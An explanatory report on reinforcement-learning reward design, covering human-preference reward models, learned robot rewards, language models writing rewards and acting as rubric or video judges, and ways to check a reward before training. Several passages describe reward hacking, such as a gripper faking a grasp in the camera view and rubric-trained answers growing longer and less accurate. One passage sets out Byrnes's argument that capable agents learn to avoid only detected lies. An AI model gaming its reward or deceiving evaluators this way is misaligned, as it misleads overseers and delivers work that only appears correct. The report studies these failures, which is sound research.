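*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a research programme. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it. This separation lets a designer ask whether bad behaviour comes from a bad reward or a badly trained agent, and switch to a better learning algorithm without collecting the judgements again.

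The programme depends on the assumptions that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note an exception to the second assumption in yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

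For results too complex for a person to judge alone, they propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the person evaluate the next agent. To judge a long novel, for instance, a person might use one assistant that summarises the plot and another that looks for contradictions. They stress that success isn't guaranteed, and they leave aside whose preferences to learn.

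Text suits the method because most people can choose between two summaries more easily than they can define a good one. The language model is the agent, its answer is the trajectory, and the reward model gives the whole answer one score. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

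By 2025, developers had moved part of this training away from learned rewards. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run tests on the code. DeepSeek used such checks to train its R1 model's reasoning and avoided neural reward models at that stage because of reward hacking. It still used them for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple program can test. In such areas, language models now supply many of the judgements that people used to make.

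### Reward models for many robot tasks

Robotics researchers have moved towards learned rewards because a robot that can attempt hundreds of tasks would otherwise need hundreds of hand-written tests. They now train general reward models that estimate from a video how well the robot followed an instruction.

A successful demonstration is easy to label because the designer can assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. That assumption doesn't hold for a failed attempt, in which the robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses comparisons, which require only the judgement that a successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task. It also creates failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, and pairs videos with the wrong instruction so that good work on the wrong task receives no reward.

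This let them train on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot without asking people for new comparisons. In their experiments, robots that used Robometer had success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

A coarse score is less useful for training than feedback at every step. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced a model that grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) tested this model on opening a simulated microwave. The model did better than a bare success signal but worse than all the learned rewards that gave feedback at every step.

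Feedback at every step is also what current models do worst. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators ranked finished attempts well enough to select good ones or filter a dataset, and a general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked them better than any specialised reward model. But none reliably lowered its score when the robot lost progress. Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to catch, because it looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

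The survey also cites an experiment in which training against a fixed reward model raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. For now, a designer can reasonably use these models to choose between finished attempts. Using one as the only reward, with no independent test of success, is much riskier.

### People do not choose as the formula assumes

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a widely used approximation of human choices. Some of the error in human answers is ordinary noise. In the Atari games, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from a program that knew the score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven rates. Collecting more answers can compensate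 for much of this noise.

A systematic difference is harder to fix. Suppose each step in the grid gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Nearly everyone would choose a clip of three steps towards the goal over a clip of three steps away from it. But both clips have a return of −3, so the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and their co-authors propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available, so steps away from the goal have high regret and steps towards it have none. In their 2022 paper on models of human preference, also cited in the section on hand-written rewards, they found that regret predicted real people's choices better than the sum of rewards did. They also proved that with unlimited data, a model based on regret can recover a reward with the same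 best policies as the true one, while the standard model sometimes can't.

If people judge by regret and the software uses the standard formula, the network learns to reward steps towards the goal. This often helps, as it did in Enduro. But the learned numbers describe good moves in the training environment, like a shaped reward, and may be wrong when the goal or the walls move. Fitting the reward with a regret formula instead is difficult because the software first has to estimate the best available decisions.

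Comparisons have a clear advantage over demonstrations because the designer can choose what to ask about, including situations that an expert would never get into. A careful driver's trips don't show how large the penalty for a crash should be, but a choice between a slow, safe journey and a fast one with a near miss gives some evidence about it.

### When the behaviour only looks right

Even a reward model that predicts people's judgements perfectly will reproduce their mistakes. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper in the camera's line of sight, where it looked like a grasp although the robot held nothing. The evaluators approved because they couldn't judge depth in the video. Adding thick white lines to the scene made the depth visible and solved the problem.

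That remedy worked because the researchers noticed the trick. A person who reads a long technical answer may prefer the confident version to the correct one, and a visual cue such as a white line won't show them which is correct. Collecting more comparisons from the same people doesn't help, because they will repeat the mistake.

Recursive reward modelling is meant to help people evaluate an agent's work by giving them AI assistants. For example, an assistant that checks each quotation against its source makes it harder for the agent to deceive evaluators with false quotations. But the assistants are also trained on human judgements, and flaws in their training can carry over to the next agent. The approach is most promising where people can verify the assistant's help, such as when it points to the exact line that contains an error.

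### Human judgement or measured consequences

In a 2025 essay, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, argue that agents should instead learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. When a rater scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, the agent can't discover a strategy that is better than the rater realises. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards based on measurements, such as exam results, energy use or the strength of a new material. A person's report also counts if it describes a consequence. For example, a report from someone who has eaten a cake is better evidence of whether it was good than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

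A reward based on measurements can still use human feedback. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, then adjust the combination based on the user's later satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

Measurements solve the problem of the confident wrong answer, at least when the consequences arrive soon enough to learn from. But someone must again choose which outcomes to measure and how to weight them. A fitness agent rewarded for recorded steps earns the same reward if the user's dog wears the tracker. If the user finds out and objects, the network can lower the weight on steps, but this only helps with tricks that somebody notices.

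Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the proposal leaves the central question open, because a flexible way of choosing among reward functions is useful only if some of them are good. He thinks every reward function in the proposed family would make a very capable agent behave dangerously.

His reason applies to human judgements as much as to step counts. Nearly all rewards in use depend only on outward behaviour and its results, so they can punish only the lies that somebody detects. In the agent's experience, "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" earn the same reward except when it lies successfully, in which case the second rule earns more. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn the second rule and to behave well only while it might be caught.

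Byrnes therefore calls for research on rewards that also depend on what happens inside the agent. Curiosity bonuses already do this in a simple way, because they depend on the agent's own predictions. His main example is human social feeling. People can feel pride or shame when nobody is watching, by imagining what a friend would think. He takes this as evidence that a learning system can have rewards that support honesty in private, although nobody yet knows how to write such a reward as code.

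Byrnes's argument concerns agents far more capable than a robot that does backflips, and it is based on reasoning and an analogy with the brain rather than on experiments. It also assumes that the agent will discover successful lies during training or work out that lying would earn reward. His alternative, a reward based on reading the agent's thoughts, has a similar weakness because it would favour bad thoughts that the reading tool misses. The tool would therefore have to withstand the same pressure from training as a human judge.

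Byrnes also warns that a good reward may not be enough, since an agent acts on what it has learned to value, which can differ from the reward. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they expect it to be rewarding. He accepts that some settings of a good reward function would have to be found by trial and error. But tests can't reproduce every situation the agent will later meet, and he thinks researchers first have to use theory to find a family of rewards that contains at least some safe ones.

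## Using language models to write the reward or act as the judge

Byrnes wants a theory of which rewards are safe, but most designers currently work by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards this way, and 89% called the results suboptimal. A language model can write the reward function as a program, which then runs without the model. It can also score the agent's behaviour in place of a person.

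### The Eureka loop

Eureka automates the trial and error. The designer supplies a short description of the task, the simulator's source code without any reward, and a fitness function that scores a trained policy. The fitness function is the task metric under another name. The system then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the code and writes 16 reward functions as short Python programs that report each of their terms separately.
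2. The training software trains a new policy on every reward that runs without errors.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and the system picks out the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, with a record of how its terms and the fitness changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

One search lasts five rounds and produces 80 rewards. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so a single task could take 400 training runs. This was practical only because their simulator runs on graphics chips and can train policies up to a thousand times faster than older simulators.

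In one example from Ma and colleagues, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward was the sum of an orientation term and the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip. Adding the distance was a mistake, because the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A later version replaced d with exp(−10d), which is 1 at contact and falls to 0.37 at a distance of 0.1. It also made the orientation term steeper and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The record of separate terms helps with such repairs, because a fitness score shows that a reward failed but not which term was at fault. When they reported only the fitness, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

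The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, using 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on 24 tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52%. The training settings favoured the human rewards because researchers had tuned the settings for them. But Eureka chose its rewards from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that was used to score the final comparison, while the human rewards were taken unchanged from the benchmarks.

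In 20 of the tasks, the fitness function only tested for success. Eureka is therefore another way to turn a sparse reward into a dense one, provided that some candidate rewards lead to success. If every policy fails, they all have the same fitness, and only the record of reward terms can guide the next revision.

Ma and colleagues tried starting Eureka's search from a human-written reward. On every task where they tried it, this worked better than either the human reward or Eureka alone. They suspect that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them. A designer who already has a draft reward should therefore start the search from it.

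### Watching the agent and keeping the good parts

A fitness score may not show how the agent succeeded. In a simulated delivery task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target, but Eureka found a reward that led the robot to throw the package. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having GPT-5 examine videos of the trained policies. The system splits the instruction into subtasks, and GPT-5 scores each video on each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system uses the average score to choose which reward to keep and the explanations to revise it.

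In the delivery task, an early policy moved the box to the target by leaning its torso on it. In response to the weak hand contact, GPT-5 rewrote the reward to multiply the credit for moving the box by the weaker of the two hand contacts, so a robot with only one hand on the box earned nothing for pushing it. The policy already succeeded every time early in the search, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the later rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy.

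| Tasks | Reward | Follows the instruction (0 to 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Human-written, dense | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Eureka also used GPT-5 in this comparison, so the difference comes from the method. Watching the videos made little difference on the short tabletop tasks, where the numbers already contained enough information, but a much larger one on the humanoid tasks. However, the scores for following the instruction came from GPT-4.1, and Lee and colleagues didn't check them against human judgements.

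The system in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also learns from videos, and it keeps every past experiment so that it can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse. People preferred its robots in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons with other methods, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference.

Their results also show that a video model's rating can be far from a measurement. When a four-legged robot had to trot, one of the older methods received 4.61 out of 5 from the video model but only 9.8% on a measure computed from the simulator. The measure multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping the right speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so a failure on any one of them brings the total close to zero, and the video model's rating did not reflect whatever went wrong here.

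Eureka rewrites the whole reward in each round and can lose a good term. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the terms as separate modules, each with a name and description. It weights each module partly by the language model's assessment and partly by how closely the module's reward tracked the task metric during training. If all the new versions do clearly worse than the best so far, it returns to the previous set of modules.

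Each method had about 80 training runs per task. MLREF's average score was 25.2% above the best alternative on seven tasks that Liu and colleagues classify as locomotion, and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks. But MLREF had the best result on only four of the seven and two of the ten. Among the locomotion tasks, its lead clearly exceeded the variation between runs on only one, in which a robot arm had to open a cabinet. Its lead in manipulation came from two tasks. On the other eight, Eureka averaged 0.74 and MLREF 0.73.

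The choice of language model mattered more than the modules. On three test tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut the average score to 41% of the full system's, while removing the store of modules cut it to 73%. Upgrading the model is probably a better first step than adopting a more elaborate search.

### Where the objective comes from

A person still defines success in all of these systems. Eureka and MLREF select rewards using a task metric that someone wrote beforehand, so they speed up the search for a training reward without changing the objective. If the metric ignores a violent gait, the search can select a reward that produces one. Ma and colleagues saw this with a running humanoid. After a person described what was wrong with its movements, GPT-4 wrote a reward that produced a slightly slower but steadier run. A large majority of 20 users preferred it to the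 run produced using the original metric.

The Reward Design Agent and ROOT replace the metric with a written instruction and a video model's interpretation of it. This suits a task such as trotting, which is easier to recognise than to define. But any mistake in the model's interpretation becomes part of the objective, as happened with the trotting robot that scored 4.61.

The search also takes a lot of compute. *RF-Agent* (2026), another system of this kind, lists repeated policy training and many language model calls as its main limitation. Lee and colleagues found that success on two representative tasks rose from 0.20 with one candidate per round to 1.0 with eight, but every candidate needs its own training run.

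### Asking for comparisons instead of code

The simplest option that needs no training runs is to describe the task to a language model and ask for the finished reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks described earlier. Each task had two known rewards, representing different aims, which they hid from the model that wrote the new reward. That model received either a realistic description, resembling what a careful official or doctor might write, or a detailed one, written by a model that had seen the true reward's code. The detailed description often included exchange rates between outcomes. For example, it might state that having one more percent of the population critically ill is as bad as the strictest lockdown.

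The EARS method has two stages. In the first, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list possible objectives, drop those the available data can't measure, and write a short program for each of the rest. They also estimate the range of each outcome's total over a whole run.

In the second stage, the software invents trajectories by picking totals at random within those ranges. One trajectory might have few critical cases and a long lockdown, while another has more cases and looser rules. The software looks for pairs that the remaining candidate weights rank most inconsistently. For each pair, a language model given the task description picks the better trajectory, by majority vote over three queries. Finally, the software computes weights that fit all the answers, without ever having run the environment.

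The table shows how well each reward ranked real trajectories, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as before:

| Task and aim | Realistic description: code | Realistic description: comparisons | Detailed description: code | Detailed description: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: limit illness, strictness and sudden changes | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
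| Insulin: cost first | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps and comfort | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

If there are no ties, a reward that scores 0.27 puts about 36% of pairs in the wrong order, and one that scores 0.85 misorders about 7%. A remaining pandemic task also penalised tightening the rules while infections were low. On that task, the model didn't produce a well-aligned reward by writing the code directly, even from the detailed description, and comparisons based on that description reached only 0.32.

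More detail didn't reliably help the model that wrote code. In the version of the insulin task where health came first, it scored 0.16 with no description of the aims, only slightly less than with either description. The differences between the three scores are well within the error of an experiment with three runs. One likely reason is that small numbers per step can add up to absurd totals, as they can in hand-written rewards. An insulin run has 5,760 steps, so a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 57.6.

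Comparisons did worse than code in the traffic task with three aims, where the realistic description led to a score of about zero for comparisons and 0.27 for code. Neither score is good enough to use, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain the failure. Code also did slightly better when the only aim was average speed and the description was detailed, since that reward is a single line with no trade-offs.

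A separate test used the true reward instead of a language model to answer the comparisons, and the method scored between 0.71 and 0.94 in the pandemic and insulin tasks. In the pandemic task where the model's answers led to 0.32, the true answers led to 0.73. The outcomes the model had chosen were therefore good enough for a much better reward, and most of the loss came from its answers. The choice of outcomes also mattered, since the scores in the two insulin tasks fell to 0.44 and 0.07 when the software compared raw simulator readings instead.

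A thousand comparisons at three queries each require 3,000 queries, which is far more than one request for code but still takes much less compute than training hundreds of policies. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested only rankings. They didn't train agents on the resulting rewards, and an agent may find trajectories unlike any in the ranking test.

### Rewards from checkable answers and software tests

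When the agent is a language model, the judge that needs the least computation is an ordinary program, such as the answer checks and software tests that DeepSeek used for R1. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer from a marked place, converts it to a standard form, and compares it with the solution. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Comparing two numbers takes almost no compute, and even a large set of tests needs no calls to a language model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe training on such checks as highly effective in mathematics and programming. They also caution that in other work, models improved substantially even when the reward was spurious. A rising test score therefore doesn't prove that the reward was sound.

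The error rate of these checks depends on the stored answers and the tests. A crude comparison rejects "1/2" when the stored answer is 0.5. Tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. For example, if the tests for a leap-year program try only 2000, 2023 and 2024, a program that accepts every year divisible by four passes, although it is wrong about 1900. The designer can estimate both kinds of error by reading a sample of accepted and rejected answers before training.

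Checking the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes scoring criteria that penalise spurious mathematical steps that a right-or-wrong reward would accept. It also reports a study in which combining answer checks for closed problems with scored criteria for open questions worked better than using either alone.

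### A rubric with weights

Medical advice or a scientific explanation has no single correct answer to compare with. A rubric breaks the quality of such an answer into criteria, and a language model decides whether the answer meets each one. Let g be 1 if the judge finds that a criterion holds and 0 if not, and let w be its weight, which is negative for faults. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, the reward is

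R = [ Σ w·g over the positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over the negative ones ] / Σ |w|.

An answer earns points for meeting good criteria and for avoiding faults, and the result always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a seven-year-old with a mild fever. A short answer covers the main points but leaves out the dose, while a long answer covers everything on the list.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
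|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends fluids and rest | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs that need a doctor | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that paracetamol or ibuprofen can ease discomfort | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to check the dose for the child's age | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −6 | No | No |
| Reward | | 18/20 = 0.90 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

If the long answer also recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children, it still earns a perfect score because no criterion mentions aspirin.

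The designer can add a criterion for aspirin with a weight of −10. The short answer then scores 28/30, or 0.93, and the long one 20/30, or 0.67. But an empty answer, which avoids both faults, also rises from 0.30 to 16/30, or 0.53. Adding more penalties further narrows the gap between a good answer and an empty one.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, avoids this by using a veto. Only the positive criteria earn points, and a confirmed pitfall cancels them all. The short answer would then earn 12/14, or 0.86, while the aspirin answer and the empty answer would both earn 0. The veto makes false alarms costly, since one mistaken report of a pitfall wipes out a good answer, so it is best kept for serious faults that the judge can recognise reliably. V-Rubrics also blends the result with a check of the final answer:

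R = α·R_answer + (1 − α)·R_rubric,

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets the share of the reward that depends on the final answer.

Some criteria can be checked without a language model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each criterion as checkable or fuzzy. A program checks items such as a time, a list or a mathematical expression against a stored target, and the language model judges only what depends on meaning. In the fever example, a program could check a stated dose against a table, but a model would have to decide whether the warning signs are clear.

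### Cost and error rates of rubric judges

Rubric judges can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small language model for 50 steps on instructions with about seven criteria each, and the judge cost about $12. Each step used 32 instructions with eight answers to each, so the judge scored 12,800 answers at about a tenth of a cent each. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria for content and facts.

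Cheaper judges can make many more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The table gives the share of all judgements in which the judge accepted a criterion that the panel rejected, or the reverse:

| Judge | Medical: wrongly accepted | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
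|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The panel makes mistakes, though it agrees with human experts about as well as they agree with each other. Small error rates add up over a rubric. With ten criteria and independent errors, a judge that wrongly accepts 4.8% of them gives about 39% of answers undeserved credit on at least one criterion, and a judge that wrongly accepts 10.3% does so for about 66%.

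Most of the undeserved credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found during training came from the judge reading answers too generously. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answers never made, or gave credit for merely addressing the right general topic. A designer can reduce the first problem by splitting criteria such as "names the drug and its maximum dose" in two.

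Several judges may do better than one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a group of judges as the reward during training, and it cites earlier work in which a panel of smaller models beat a single large one at evaluation. If three judges each make an error 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But real judges share weaknesses, and voting removes much less error when they tend to be wrong about the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made the different kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions.

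Even an accurate judge can't make up for a poor rubric. After training a model on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers with those from before training. A panel of judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

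The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for truth or penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6%. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. These are correlations from one training run per setting on a small model with seven billion parameters, but they match the fever example, where the easiest way to get a perfect score was to mention everything.

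A designer can check whether a rubric is missing criteria by asking model judges, or preferably people, to compare a few hundred answers without seeing the rubric. If they prefer the lower-scoring answers, the rubric needs new criteria, and using a more accurate judge to apply it won't fix the problem.

### Judging robots from video

A robot's success is often visible, so a model that interprets images can replace the human rater. *OSCAR* (2026), a system that generates videos of robots at work, used GPT-5 to judge success from the instruction and 32 frames of each video. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 78 of 100 real clips. It recognised 33 of the 50 successes and wrongly accepted five of the 50 failures.

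The value of a judge that rewards about two thirds of successes and 10% of failures depends on how often the robot succeeds. If a robot early in training succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards 33 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so about three quarters of the rewards go to failures. If the robot succeeds half the time, only 13% of the rewards go to failures.

The robot can still learn from this, because a success earns a reward 66% of the time and a failure only 10%. As with the image classifiers in the previous section, the greater danger is that the judge regularly rewards one kind of failure, such as an object that stops just short of the target, and the robot learns to produce it.

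The usual precaution is to raise the threshold for counting an attempt as a success. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) used Robometer, the general robot reward model from the previous section, and required an estimated success probability of at least 0.85. A higher threshold rejects more failures but also more successes, and the robot can't learn if none of its attempts are rewarded.

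A graded score is often easier to learn from than a success-or-failure reward. In three simulated tasks, *RoboReward* trained image models to give different kinds of reward and then trained robots on each. Scores for progress, either continuous or from 1 to 5, worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal. Learned success-or-failure rewards did much worse, probably because a wrong score on a five-point scale is often off by only one point, while a wrong success-or-failure judgment reverses the whole reward. More accurate reward models also led to more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83, so it is useful to test a judge's accuracy on labelled videos before training a robot with it.

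The same project tested 22 image models on 2,831 videos of real robots, and none did well on every kind of task. A real robot learned better from the scores of an eight-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose than from those of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it learned best from human scores.

Speed also limits how often an image model can give a reward. In the tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues trained each candidate policy for 50 million steps, and calling a large model at every step would be far too slow. Their system uses fast reward code to do the scoring during training and uses the image model only to examine sample runs from finished policies. The agent then has far fewer chances to exploit the image model's mistakes, because the model influences the choice among 20 candidate rewards rather than millions of updates to the policy.

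## Checking a reward function before training on it

The usual way to check a reward is to train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change some numbers and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, the source of the 92% figure in the previous section, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners about the last reward they had designed. Most judged it by watching the trained agent or plotting its performance, and only two scored example trajectories, which needs no further training.

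Testing a reward by training an agent on it is slow, and the result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward looks bad if the algorithm fails to optimise it, and that a bad reward can also look good. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, then C, then B. In training, the agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

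### Rewards fitted to one learner

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the learner. They used a version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid in which a run lasts 200 steps and the designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and counted the training steps on which each agent was not hungry. With one reward, the count was about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

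The researchers also ranked all the rewards by performance at each of the two discount factors. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they ranked 107 rewards under each of four learning algorithms, the highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.25. They had removed only the most obviously wrong rewards from the large set, so some of the disagreement may come from rewards whose best policy changes with the discount factor.

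A reward that suits one learner is not necessarily a mistake, since the best reward in the original Hungry-Thirsty experiments also made up for the learner's limits. But a designer who changes the algorithm should expect to tune the reward again. If researchers tune a reward for their own algorithm, it is unfair to compare other algorithms with theirs on that reward.

The same thing happened when people did the tuning. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried earlier did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, since one algorithm is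 enough, but some of the gaps were very large. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

### Scoring states one at a time

More seriously, 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues computed these policies directly, so a weak learner can't explain the failures. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were correct, so someone who watched agents only in that layout would have missed most of the errors.

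The researchers had asked the participants to think aloud, and this revealed the main cause. Most of them (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the numbers up. One participant reasoned that having neither need is best, having both is worst, and being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger:

| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
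|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this participant's four-by-four grid, and ignore discounting. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, so it reaches the food without getting thirsty only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the time. Even then, it earns 2.7 points on the way there and 10 from about ten steps of eating, then loses 9 on the nine thirsty steps back, for a total of about 3.7 points in 28 steps. If it stays at the water for those 28 steps, it earns up to 8.4.

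This tuning was unnecessary, because a reward of 1 for each step without hunger is exactly the task metric and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

People can be wrong more often when they state a goal and leave the numbers to a program than when they set the rewards themselves. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested both methods with fifteen participants, most of whom had no training in AI. They watched videos of a robot and specified its behaviour, once by choosing facts that should be true at the end and once by giving points for actions. Their rewards were correct in 47% of cases and their goals in 18%. The most common mistake with goals was to include something that was true only on the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end.

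The advantage for rewards disappeared in two follow-up studies. In one, which had only five participants, the videos also showed which facts stopped being true, and goals were correct 73% of the time and rewards 67%. In the other, a simpler version with 15 participants, both were correct 67% of the time. People still strongly preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found them easier, and specifying a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward.

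Rani and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their tasks involved no chance, and they counted a reward as correct if it led to the behaviour in the video, even if other behaviour would have earned just as much. Most of Booth and colleagues' participants also succeeded by a similar standard, since their rewards worked in the easy layout. The experts' errors appeared when the layout changed, and Rani and colleagues didn't test that kind of change.

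### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Since the typical error is to judge single steps, a natural check is to compare whole trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is the score from −1 to 1 that several earlier experiments in this report used. A person ranks some trajectories, a program computes their returns under the proposed reward and discount factor, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

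σ = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) ].

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the reward's ranking and the person's, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

Five trajectories form ten pairs. If the reward orders eight pairs as the person does and reverses the other two, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If it instead gives equal returns to both trajectories in each of those two pairs, the coefficient is 8/√(10 × 8), or about 0.89, so a tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does.

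The person can also rank gambles, such as a policy that crashes on one drive in ten. The car reward from the section on hand-written rewards ranks a successful drive, staying parked and a crash in the order most people would, so the coefficient for these three outcomes is a perfect 1. But it ranks the policy that sometimes crashes above staying parked, and most people would rank it below. With that policy included, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and the coefficient falls to 4/6, or 0.67.

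This example also shows a limit of the coefficient, which gives every pair the same weight. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, so a single reversal lowers the score by only 0.03, whether it involves a slightly slower route or a crash. The designer should therefore look at the reversed pairs as well as the score.

Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair start in the same state, or in states drawn from the same distribution. This is because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return. Suppose one trajectory has a return of 5 and starts at a potential of 10, and another has a return of 3 and starts at a potential of 0. Their shaped returns are −5 and 3, so their order flips even though shaping doesn't change the best policy.

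### Two small studies with practitioners

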